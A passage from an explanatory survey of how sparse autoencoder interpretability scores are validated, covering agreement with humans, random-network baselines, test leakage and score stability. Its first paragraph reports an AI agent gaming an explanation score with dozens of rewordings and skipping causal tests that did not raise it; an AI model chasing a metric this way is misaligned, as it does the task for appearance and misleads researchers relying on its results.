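Their agent is a clearer example of the risk of using scores as a target. It drifted towards explanations like Delphi's because those scored well. On one latent, it tried 45 rewordings seeking a two-point gain, without investigating further. It rarely used its tool for testing effects on output because those findings did not raise the score. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation beat both the agent and Delphi.

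### Mistakes that people and scorers share

Agreement with people is also limited as evidence because both can make the same mistake. A latent may stay inactive on texts very like its examples, as happens in feature absorption. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, call the chance that a latent activates on texts similar to its examples its sensitivity. They measure it without an explanation:

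1. Collect 15 short texts that activate the latent, ten of them from its strongest activations.
2. Show these to a language model and have it write ten similar texts.
3. Run the new texts through the original model and SAE. The share that activates the latent is its sensitivity.

In early trials, adding an automated explanation to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. Tian and colleagues think this was because some explanations are too general and leave out information that the examples contain.

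They applied the method to an SAE with a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. From a sample of 10,000, they kept the 2,061 that were active often enough and still responded when their examples were shortened. Sensitivity correlated with the auto-interpretation score at only 0.24. Some of the disagreement came from errors in that score, since latents with high sensitivity but low scores mostly looked interpretable on inspection. But of the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

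In this work, 82 of 1,347 interpretable latents (about 6%) had poor sensitivity, although Parkhamchuk and Payne cite it as showing that most do. The share could be higher among the latents that the researchers filtered out, which were rarer or needed more context. Average sensitivity fell as SAEs became wider.

To check that the generated texts were fair tests, people compared each of 102 texts with examples for a latent that had a high auto-interpretation score, without knowing where the text came from. They called 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the latent "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. They rated only one of the 62 as unrelated.

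Some texts resemble a latent's activating examples but do not activate it. A person and an automated scorer would both wrongly expect the latent to activate on these texts, so their agreement would be high despite the error. Standard tests rarely reveal this because they include few such texts.

### The same task and the same question

People and models doing the same task can give similar individual answers but still score latents differently. In the *C²R* study, three annotators wrote their own explanation of each latent and then predicted which of 15 new texts would activate it. They gave nearly the same answers as GPT-5-mini, but the correlations between their latent scores and the model's ranged from 0.63 to 0.86.

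Nearly all the scores were high. Average accuracy for these kinds of SAE was about 92%, or roughly one mistake in 15 texts, so one different answer can move a latent from average to perfect. The test shows that GPT-5-mini can stand in for a person when answering such questions, but the test is less informative about which latents are best.

Conflicts can be larger over judgements of quality. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three researchers each labelled some latents of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B by hand, and a classifier extended their labels to the rest. For comparison, a rule sorted the latents using automatic scores and other statistics. The rule correctly classified only 10% of the noisy latents, those with no coherent pattern, and classified 58% of them as well explained. The researchers' labels were correct for 67% to 87% of the noisy latents, but for only 55% to 75% of the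 well-explained ones, compared with 84% for the rule.

The scores probably failed less badly than the study suggests. The rule used cutoffs meant for rough screening, and the reference labels for the 233 latents in the comparison reflect one author's judgement, made with help from a language model. The three researchers also agreed only moderately with each other, with a Cohen's kappa (read in the same way as Fleiss's) of 0.48 to 0.66, so no score could match all of them.

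However, people and models can agree even when they rate quality, a task with no right answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, study explanations that connect what activates a latent with what it makes the model write. For example, a latent might respond to cats and promote words such as "cute". A language model rated, from 1 to 5, how well the evidence supported each connection. Two researchers rated 40 of the same explanations for plausibility, without seeing the model's scores or each other's. Their ratings had Spearman correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the model's and 0.865 with each other. The sample deliberately included low, middle and high scores, which makes strong correlations easier to get.

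Where correlations were high, people and models were answering nearly the same question. In an intruder test, passages with no clear pattern are hard for both, so their scores rise and fall together even if the model makes more mistakes. When experts judge an explanation by whether it is readable, covers weak activations and describes effects on output, a detection score leaves out much of what they care about. A more capable scorer would fix the error in the "so far" example, but detection still wouldn't measure readability. Researchers can therefore have some confidence in replacing people with a model for intruder tests on latents like those already checked. They have much weaker grounds for treating a high detection score as a sign that people would find the explanation good.

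## Whether a high score shows that real structure was found

A metric's agreement with human judgement doesn't show that a unit reflects anything in the model. To test whether it does, researchers use a null baseline, a system from which they have removed the structure the metric is supposed to measure. If the baseline also scores highly, a high score on the real system is weak evidence of that structure.

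### Dead salmon and random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts a well-known example from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the standard analysis. Activity in parts of the salmon's brain appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 regions and a 5% threshold, about 500 would pass by chance.

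*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on a BERT language model with random weights. Several components of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests would remove these correlations. But a simple classifier trained on the activations also predicted sentiment better than chance, and the correction doesn't remove that result, because a random network still passes on some information about which words it received.

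The remedy is to compare the trained network with randomised copies of it instead of with chance. If training made no difference, the trained network would score higher than all of 19 randomised copies only 5% of the time. The size of the gap matters too. Suppose 60% of latents from the trained network score above 0.8, and so do 50% of latents from a randomised copy. If a latent is equally likely to come from either network, one that scores above 0.8 has only a 55% chance of coming from the trained one.

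What a baseline tests depends on what the researchers randomise:

| Randomised part | What a similar score would show |
|---|---|
| The language model's weights | The score doesn't depend on what the model learned |
| Part of the SAE | The score doesn't depend on training that part |
| The explanation | The score doesn't depend on what the explanation says |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also points out that beating a baseline is weak evidence of real structure, because several incompatible explanations of the same network may all beat it.

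### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model. They trained SAEs on models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of each:

- In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix.
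- In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output.
- The "step 0" version was the model as saved before any training.
- The noise control kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random input vector every time it occurred, so the model never received the same word in the same form twice.

Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions, with 32 active per token. Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 latents from each SAE, and the researchers scored the explanations mainly by fuzzing.

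In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The random versions' explained variance was also much closer to the trained model's than to the control's. Loss recovered could not be used to compare the models, because a random model predicts text very badly with or without the SAE's reconstructions.

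The control shows that a latent can score well on fuzzing only if something in the input recurs in a consistent form. In a random network, a given word still has the same input vector each time it occurs, and this alone appears to be enough for high scores.

The result held when the researchers trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text. They also trained an SAE with a badly undersized dictionary on the 1-billion-parameter model. It had only twice as many latents as dimensions, with four active at a time. It reconstructed activations clearly worse than the standard SAE, but its auto-interpretation scores were similar.

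The study used one family of models and one explainer, and a sample of 100 latents could miss a small difference between two SAEs. The random versions also scored relatively badly in the smallest models. The study therefore shows the overlap only in particular settings, though these include the largest model tested, which matters because researchers mostly want to interpret large models.

### Token entropy

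Heap and colleagues expected the trained models to have more abstract latents, and tested this with a simple statistic called token entropy. It is calculated by finding the share of a latent's activation that falls on each token across its strongest examples, then applying the entropy formula used in codebook perplexity to those shares. A latent active only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0. One with half its activation on "development" and a quarter each on "growth" and "investment" has an entropy of 1.04.

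Average entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones in trained models, but in random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Most of the randomly sampled latents that the researchers show from random models respond to a single token, such as "trainers", "small" or "Stark". The explainer's description of the "Stark" latent, "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something", is harder to understand than the latent itself.

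Entropy alone does not measure quality, since the noise control had the highest entropy. Its latents were active on many unrelated tokens and had poor explanations. The trained model differed in having some latents with both high entropy and a high fuzzing score, meaning they responded to many different tokens in a way that one explanation could predict. In random models, scores tended to fall as entropy rose.

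A low-entropy latent can still reflect something the model learned. In one of the SAEs that Bricken and colleagues trained, more than a hundred latents responded mainly to "the", each in a different context, such as physics. All of these would have low token entropy, like the latent for "trainers", even though a latent for "the" in physics texts depends on the surrounding words. Heap and colleagues call entropy only an indirect measure of abstractness.

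Another way to separate trained from random models is to train several SAEs that differ only in their random starting point and check whether the same latents reappear. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2 also reached high detection scores, but their latents did not reappear from one SAE to the next.

### How an average can favour the random model

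Heap and colleagues contrast their result with *Towards Monosemanticity*, which they say found that auto-interpretation scores separate trained one-layer models from random ones. They suggest that the gap in scores shrinks as models grow, as it did within the Pythia family. But the earlier study's results are more mixed than they describe.

Bricken and colleagues randomised their model by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix. Human ratings favoured the trained model, but the median auto-interpretation score was higher for the randomised one. The human comparison was not entirely neutral, because three of the 14 points in the rating scheme were for effects on output that fit the interpretation, and a network with shuffled weights could hardly earn them.

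The random model's latents fell into two groups by score. Some responded to a single token, which made them very easy to predict from an explanation such as "the word 'file'". The random model had more of these than the trained one, and they responded only to their token even at weak activations. The rest responded to seemingly arbitrary mixtures of contexts and scored about as badly as ordinary neurons. Outside the single-token group, the trained model's latents scored better than the random model's.

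An invented example shows how the random model can come out ahead overall:

| | Single-token latents | Their average score | Average score of the rest | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 30% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Random model | 75% | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

The random model has more of the easy kind of latent, but it is no better on either kind. Reporting the two groups separately would show this with almost no extra work, since the researcher already has the examples needed to sort the latents.

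One of Bricken and colleagues' automatic scores did distinguish the trained model from the random one. A language model read each explanation and predicted which tokens the latent would make more likely to come next. Median accuracy was 74% for the trained model's latents, 53% for its neurons, and 50%, or chance, for the random model's latents. An SAE is trained only on activations, without access to the weights that come after them. So if a latent's effect on the output fits an explanation based on its inputs, patterns in the text alone can't account for the match.

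### Structure that comes from the text

One reply to these results is that SAEs trained on random networks do find real structure, which comes from the text. Heap and colleagues take this possibility seriously and give a short argument for it. Suppose the input to a layer is **x** = D**z** + noise, where **z** lists a few active properties of the text and the columns of the matrix D are their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

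$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z} + W \cdot \text{noise}$$

The same few properties are still active, and only their directions have changed. An SAE that could recover them from the input may therefore also be able to recover them from the output.

Real layers also apply a nonlinear function, so Heap and colleagues ran simulations. They built inputs from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and used Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread as a control. SAEs needed far fewer active latents to represent the structured inputs than to represent the noise. After both were passed through a small random network, the difference was much smaller, because the outputs were fairly sparse in both cases. Random networks may therefore create some apparent structure as well as preserve structure from the text. The researchers leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

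The reply is stronger for language than for some other data. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare and meaningful, so an SAE that looks for rare, recurring patterns will find words even if the model has learned nothing. In chess, a useful concept such as a fork, where one piece attacks two others, need not appear in the data as a rare, recurring pattern. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones.

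If this reply is right, the high scores are correct, since the latent for "trainers" does respond to "trainers" and a person would agree. But someone who wants to know what a language model has learned could have found the same pattern by counting words. Heap and colleagues leave open whether SAEs find more than this in trained models, and claim only that average scores are not evidence that they do.

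### Good reconstruction with few true features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the SAE instead of the language model. They began with synthetic data, for which they knew the true features. These were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation combined about 20 of them. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and L0, then checked how closely any latent's direction matched each true feature.

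| Design | Features found when all were equally common | Features found when some were much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When all features were equally common, the three failing designs still explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were more common than others, all four designs explained about 71%. Explained variance therefore did not distinguish TopK, which found 43% of the features, from designs that found less than a tenth.

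The spread of frequencies explains much of the second result. The most common features appeared in about one activation in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Almost all the features the SAEs found were common ones. At these frequencies, the most common 7% to 9% of features account for 50% to 59% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct well while missing most features. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for a rare behaviour, but less so for anyone describing what the model usually does.

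Some SAEs failed even when all features were equally common, so frequency can't explain those failures. These SAEs reconstructed the activations from the wrong directions, which the theory behind sparse reconstruction allows. With 20 active directions, the simple condition guaranteeing a unique solution requires every pair of directions to have a cosine similarity below about 0.026, but random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a similarity of around 0.1. Still, TopK's near-perfect result shows that recovery was possible. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because it limits the number of active latents on every activation, whereas the other designs use softer limits.

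Their features were also active independently of each other, unlike those in real text, so the researchers tested the same designs on a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active latents, explained variance ranged from 77% to 90%, and the four designs ranked in the same order by explained variance as by their match to the true features. The match was often poor, with an average cosine similarity of 0.31 for the worst design and 0.64 for the best. Reconstruction may therefore help in choosing between designs, even when a high value does not show that an SAE found the true features.

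### Partly random SAEs on real models

Nobody has a list of true features for a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. An SAE's encoder determines when each latent is active, and its decoder holds the direction each latent adds to the reconstruction. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values. In the frozen-encoder version, each latent responds to a random direction, and training can adjust only its threshold and the decoder. In the soft-frozen version, the decoder directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

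The main tests used a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. For interpretability, GPT-4o mini explained 200 latents per SAE, then predicted which of 100 texts activated each one. For probing, the researchers picked the one latent that best separated two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and measured how accurately a classifier could tell the classes apart using that latent. For causal editing, they replaced selected latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model answer that Paris is in Japan without changing its other answers about Paris, such as that people there speak French.

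| Test | Trained SAE | Best partly random SAE | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87–0.88 | Soft-frozen decoder |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | Frozen decoder |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | Soft-frozen decoder |
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | Soft-frozen decoder |

These results are less damaging than they look, because each row shows only the partly random SAE that did best in that row, and no single version matched the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder, for instance, scored only 0.55 on causal editing.

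The interpretability and probing tests use only the pattern of when latents are active, which the encoder sets. Both decoder versions train their encoders freely, so they do not randomise this pattern. The frozen encoder randomises it and did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 for interpretability and a probing score of 0.64. The interpretability score can therefore distinguish learned activation patterns from random ones, at least on average.

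About 22,000 of the 73,728 latents (30%) score fairly well, although what they respond to was never trained. These are probably not all accidents, because the underlying language model was fully trained, and even a random direction in its activations may pick up something the model represents. Frozen SAEs test how much SAE training adds, not whether the language model has learned anything.

### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

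The soft-frozen version produced most of the close matches, and it is much less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point **r** can be written as

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

where **u** is any direction at right angles to **r**, and training is free to choose it. In this layer's 2,304 dimensions, a random **r** is almost at right angles to any given feature, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. Training can therefore turn **u** towards the feature and reach a similarity of about 0.6, some 30 times the typical chance value.

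Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a particular feature is practically zero. They conclude that the soft-frozen SAE must be combining nearly random directions. The calculation is correct, but a similarity of 0.6 may be enough for a latent to perform much of a feature's function.

Their own tests with tighter limits help to settle this. The second column below follows from the geometry, and the last row is the fully frozen decoder with the same kind of random start:

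| Required similarity to random start | Highest similarity to a chosen feature | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | About 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | About 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | About 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 | About 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Scores for explained variance and causal editing both fall as the decoder is allowed to learn less, and fall sharply when it cannot learn at all. These two metrics therefore do respond to learned directions, although a small amount of learning is enough to achieve most of the score. Probing scores hardly change among the restricted versions, as expected, because probing depends on the encoder.

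The researchers chose the 0.8 limit after watching an ordinary SAE train. After 5% of training, it explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions had barely moved. This supports their broader point that an SAE can get most of its reconstruction score before its directions change much.

The causal editing scores also need to be compared with about 0.5, the score an edit would get by doing nothing. The score averages how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so doing nothing fails completely on the first and succeeds on the second. On a later layer of Gemma, the trained SAE scored 0.51 and the partly random ones 0.49 to 0.51. They match because none of them edits the model usefully. In the middle layer, the trained SAE's 0.72 is a real effect, and the frozen decoder's 0.55 is a much smaller one.

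Across two language models and three layers, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and partly random SAEs 30 times on each test, with three training runs per SAE. The trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20. Saying that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is therefore too strong, but the gaps are small enough that a probing score of 0.72 means little unless the reader also knows that a frozen decoder gets 0.69. The researchers say they are criticizing how the field evaluates SAEs, not SAEs themselves, and recommend reporting the gap to each baseline separately for every test.

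### Rules that never read the explanation

The remaining baseline removes only the explanation. Chen also examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia. The sample had 500 random latents from an SAE for GPT-2 small, with 1,001 tests by language models.

Because of how the tests are built, the correct answer can usually be predicted from which tokens are marked. Each activating example is a 17-token window, cut to put the strongest activation in the middle. The ninth (middle) token has the highest activation in 91.3% of these examples, so it is nearly always marked. In non-activating examples, the software marks tokens using a random procedure that seldom picks the ninth. A rule that predicts "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, and uses neither the text nor the explanation, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models, which were given both.

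The number of marked tokens is another clue. In activating examples, the software marks only tokens with at least 30% of the example's highest activation, an average of 1.9 per example. In non-activating examples, it marks as many tokens as have any activation in a typical activating example, an average of 3.6. A rule based only on this count scored 0.969.

Chen gives a limit for what any such rule can achieve:

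$$\text{Balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + \text{TV})$$

TV, the total variation distance, measures how differently the marks are distributed in activating and non-activating examples. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they never overlap. If the ninth token were marked in 96% of activating examples and in none of the others, TV would be at least 0.96, and a rule that labels an example as activating whenever its ninth token is marked would score 0.98. If the marks had the same distribution in both groups, no rule based on marks alone could beat 0.5.

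The ninth-token rule's score of 0.979 depends on which tokens were marked, and Neuronpedia does not store this. Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's code but had to infer which version had produced them. If the marks in non-activating examples were instead spread evenly at random, the rule would score 0.880. That is still above the language models' average of 0.838, but the rule would beat them in only 523 of the 1,001 tests, which could be chance. The counting rule does not depend on where the marks fall, so it is safer evidence of a leak.

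The leak differs between tests. In Neuronpedia's newer tests for Gemma, the windows are longer and the strongest activation can be anywhere, so no equivalent of the ninth-token rule works well. The counting rule still scored 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models. The current version of Delphi always marks the same position in non-activating examples, and a rule based on that position scored 0.978. No rule of this kind works on the detection test in *SAEBench*, which has no marks.

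### Whether scorers used the clues

The scorers did not necessarily exploit a leak in the test. A language model that is never shown the correct answers has no obvious way to discover that the ninth token matters. Chen checked the few examples in which the ninth-token rule gives the wrong answer, 16 for each of three language models. Each model accepted nine or ten of the 11 activating examples that the rule would reject, and rejected all five non-activating examples that it would accept. The models showed no sign of following the rule, although 16 examples are too few to exclude some influence. It is less clear whether they used the number of marks, because they tended to score higher on latents for which the counting rule worked well.

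Chen trained a small model as a scorer, using the stored examples to teach it to predict which tokens activate a latent. A version that never received an explanation did 83% as well as the full model, so most of what the full model had learned did not require an explanation. On ordinary text, the full model's score fell by 63%.

Chen also tested whether the leak changes which latents rank highest, using simulation scores from Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. For 49 latents, the average score was 0.478 on the stored examples and 0.331 on ordinary text, but the latents ranked similarly on both, with a Spearman correlation of 0.73. The stored scores correlated more strongly with the ordinary-text scores than with the scores of a rule that always picks the middle token, though the difference could be due to chance. By the criterion Chen set in advance, the study did not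 show that the leak harms rankings.

That is weaker than showing that rankings are safe. When Chen tested the criterion on artificial rankings, it detected no harm until the leak made up about 60% of the mixture, so it could miss a moderate distortion. The drop from 0.478 to 0.331 can't be attributed entirely to the leak, because the ordinary texts were also longer and included a larger share of random passages.

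Jev's score of 0.331, the earlier result that fell almost to zero with shuffled explanations, comes from a corrected test. Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere in them. Most of Jev's score came from picking the right tokens within a text. On the same windows, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so it was using the explanations too.

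### Why the baselines can't replace one another

A latent from a random network could easily pass this corrected test. The explanation "the word 'trainers'" would predict the activity of the "trainers" latent on ordinary text, and a shuffled explanation would not. The pass would be correct, since the explanation is true and a person could use it, but the latent would still reflect nothing that the model learned.

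Conversely, a latent may track something the model did learn and have an accurate explanation, but receive an inflated score because the examples gave away the answers. Correcting the examples would lower the score, but the latent would still track what the model learned.

The checks also differ in how much computing power they need. A rule that ignores the explanation needs almost none, so researchers could report one beside every fuzzing score. A random network or a frozen SAE requires a new training run. Each SAE took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, so running all three of their baselines would add about a day and a half to a comparison.

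## Whether scores are stable enough to compare methods

Researchers mostly use these scores to compare SAE designs or to compare latents within one SAE. Such comparisons mean little if the scores would change a lot when the evaluation is repeated with different example texts or a different explainer. Two studies from 2026 tested this and seem to contradict each other. Repeating the evaluation barely changed an SAE's average score in one study, but almost completely changed the ranking of latents in the other.

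### Measuring stability

Suppose a researcher scores five latents, picks new example texts and scores the same latents again:

| Latent | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The average is the same both times, but A drops from first place to fourth and E rises from last to second. The intraclass correlation (ICC) detects this by comparing the stable differences between latents with the changes within each latent:

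$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

An ICC of 1 means that each latent gets the same score every time, and 0 means that there are no stable differences between latents. Here the variance within latents is 0.024. The latents' average scores have a variance of 0.010, which is less than the 0.012 expected from noise alone. The estimated variance of the stable differences is therefore −0.002, and the ICC is −0.002/(−0.002 + 0.024), or −0.09. A value slightly below zero can be read as zero.

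Top-k overlap suits a researcher who wants only the best latents. It is the number of latents in both top-k lists divided by the number in either. The top two are A and B the first time and B and E the second, so the overlap is 1/3. For N latents, the overlap expected by chance is about k/(2N − k), which is 0.25 for k = 2 and N = 5. Dividing the observed overlap by the chance overlap gives a lift of 1.33, where 1 is no better than chance.

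Measures of stability respond differently when every score shifts by the same amount. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) distinguishes versions of the ICC that measure only consistency of order from versions that also require the same level. If every latent scored 0.2 lower the second time, the first kind of ICC would still be 1, the second would fall, and top-k overlap would not change.

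### Changing one part of the pipeline at a time

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, applied these measures to SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss model Apertus-8B. They computed simulation, detection, fuzzing and FADE's purity score for roughly 160 to 270 latents per experiment, and changed one thing at a time:

- the corpus, which was the Pile (a large mixed collection of text), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or GitHub code
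- the draw, a random choice of ten example texts from the 100 that activate a latent most strongly, repeated five times
- the explainer, which was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording, using the original explanation and three paraphrases

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia and then for Apertus:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
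| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

The researchers treat values below 0.5 as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good. Detection was the most stable score overall, and fuzzing, which never got above 0.35, was the least stable. But no score was stable when the corpus or the draw changed.

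On Pythia, two draws shared about one of their ten best latents by detection and fewer than one by simulation. Chance would give about half a latent. Fuzzing did better, with two or three shared. But when only the wording changed, about nine of the ten best latents by detection stayed the same.

### When a change of corpus is informative

A latent that scores differently on another corpus may really behave differently there. For one Pythia latent, the explainer described bacterial species when given text from the Pile and computer viruses when given GitHub code. Both explanations had high simulation scores (0.87 and 0.79), and the latent may well stand for infection in general. Another latent might respond only to legal language and have no good examples in a collection of code, so a low score there would be correct.

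This can't account for all of the instability. The Pile and C4 both contain a lot of general web text, yet van der Ben and colleagues report that the top ten latents by simulation score overlapped less between the two datasets than chance would predict. They attribute this to which texts happened to be in each sample.

### Why new draws changed the scores so much

Even the draw, which should be the least controversial choice because the latent and the corpus stay the same, can change a score substantially. One latent for algebraic equations received nearly the same explanation on all five draws, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Its detection score was 0.65 every time. The instability must therefore come from the texts used for scoring. This also limits Kim and colleagues' *DECODE* system, which treats agreement among several explainers as one sign of reliability, because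 explanations can agree almost word for word and still get very different scores.

The averages contain a further clue. These are the mean simulation scores over all latents:

| Draw | Pythia | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 5 | −0.12 | −0.13 |

The averages changed a lot, and in the same pattern for two unrelated models, as did purity. If each latent had received its own random examples, lucky and unlucky choices would have cancelled out over so many latents. One possible cause is a random seed shared by all latents, which would pick the same positions from each latent's ranked list of 100 texts.

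The ICC used for draws counts such a shift as instability, which helps explain the negative values. But the order of the latents was unstable too. Without the shift, the ICC for simulation on Pythia would rise only to about 0.1, and top-ten overlap, which shifts don't affect, was at chance level.

### Pipeline choices against SAE design

van der Ben and colleagues also compared three SAE designs: BatchTopK, Matryoshka and standard ReLU. They then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from design and how much from the four pipeline choices. For detection on Pythia, the corpus accounted for 60%, the draw for 20% and design for 1%. Design had its largest share, 15%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 46%. Pipeline choices together outweighed design for every score on both models.

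These percentages probably exaggerate the contrast. On Pythia, average detection scores differed by about 0.03 between corpora and 0.02 between designs, which is far from a ratio of 60 to 1. The shares for pipeline choices seem to include changes in individual latents, which can't be measured between designs because different SAEs have different latents.

Two runs with nominally the same settings could differ as much as two designs, which is a better reason for caution. On Apertus, BatchTopK averaged 0.70 on detection and the other two designs 0.62. But in the experiment on explainers, the same BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.62 with the same corpus and explainer. The ranking of designs also depended on the metric. On Pythia, the standard SAE beat Matryoshka on simulation, 0.76 to 0.60, but did slightly worse on detection.

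### Repeated runs of SAEBench

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six tests from *SAEBench*. One is a detection-type auto-interpretation score, two are versions of probing (classifying texts using a few latents), one is a causal editing test, and two work by removing latents.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased classifier. For example, researchers train a classifier to recognise professions from biographies in which all the doctors are men and all the nurses are women, so it can rely on gender. They then remove the N latents most closely associated with gender and test the classifier on balanced data. If removing them raises accuracy from 60% to 75%, and an unbiased classifier reaches 90%, the removal has closed half the gap, so the score is 0.5.

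Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each of several professions. Researchers remove the N latents that matter most to one classifier and measure how much the accuracy of every classifier falls. The score is the fall for that classifier minus the average fall for the others. If its accuracy falls by 20 percentage points and the others' by an average of 5, the score is 0.15.

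Chanin first ran every test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed:

| Test | Average score | Noise as share of score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Probing on 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Auto-interpretation | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

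The noise is the standard deviation over the five runs. The last column gives a threshold for comparing two SAEs that are each tested once. If the two were equally good, their scores would differ by more than this less than 5% of the time. The threshold is 3.93 times the standard deviation, a cautious multiple because five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. For TPP, the threshold is nearly as large as the score itself.

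The auto-interpretation figure depends on averaging over 1,000 latents. In another of Chanin's experiments, with 200 latents, the standard deviation was about 0.010 rather than 0.004, so the smallest reliable difference would be roughly 0.04. Korznikov and colleagues also scored 200 latents per SAE, and their trained SAE beat the best partly random one by 0.02 to 0.03, a gap too small for a single pair of runs to establish.

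### Telling SAEs apart during training

A good test should also give higher scores as an SAE trains. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, with 50 or 100 active latents, and tested them at 27 points during training. Most scores rose, but SCR and TPP fell on all four SAEs when the test removed 50 or more latents. TPP rose when the test removed ten latents, the usual setting, but SCR still fell on both BatchTopK SAEs.

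These four SAEs were deliberately different, but designers more often compare small variations. Chanin therefore also trained four versions of Matryoshka that differed in one setting, each from three random starting points. For each of 34 metrics, the analysis split the variation into differences between versions, differences between starting points, and fluctuation during training. The version accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven metrics. Noise alone would produce a share that large less than once in a thousand times.

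Four of the seven are basic training statistics: squared error, explained variance, the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions, and the share of latents that are alive. The other three are the causal editing score and two settings of the larger probing test. Auto-interpretation reached 16%, which is weak evidence of a difference. For nine metrics, including SCR and TPP with ten latents removed, each starting point produced a different winner, which is about as many metrics as we would expect if winners were picked at random.

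When the SAEs were very different, reconstruction error separated them most cleanly. Its spread across the four SAEs was 14 times its fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio was between 5 and 7 for the larger probing test and 1.8 for auto-interpretation.

### Why a precise metric can still be the wrong one

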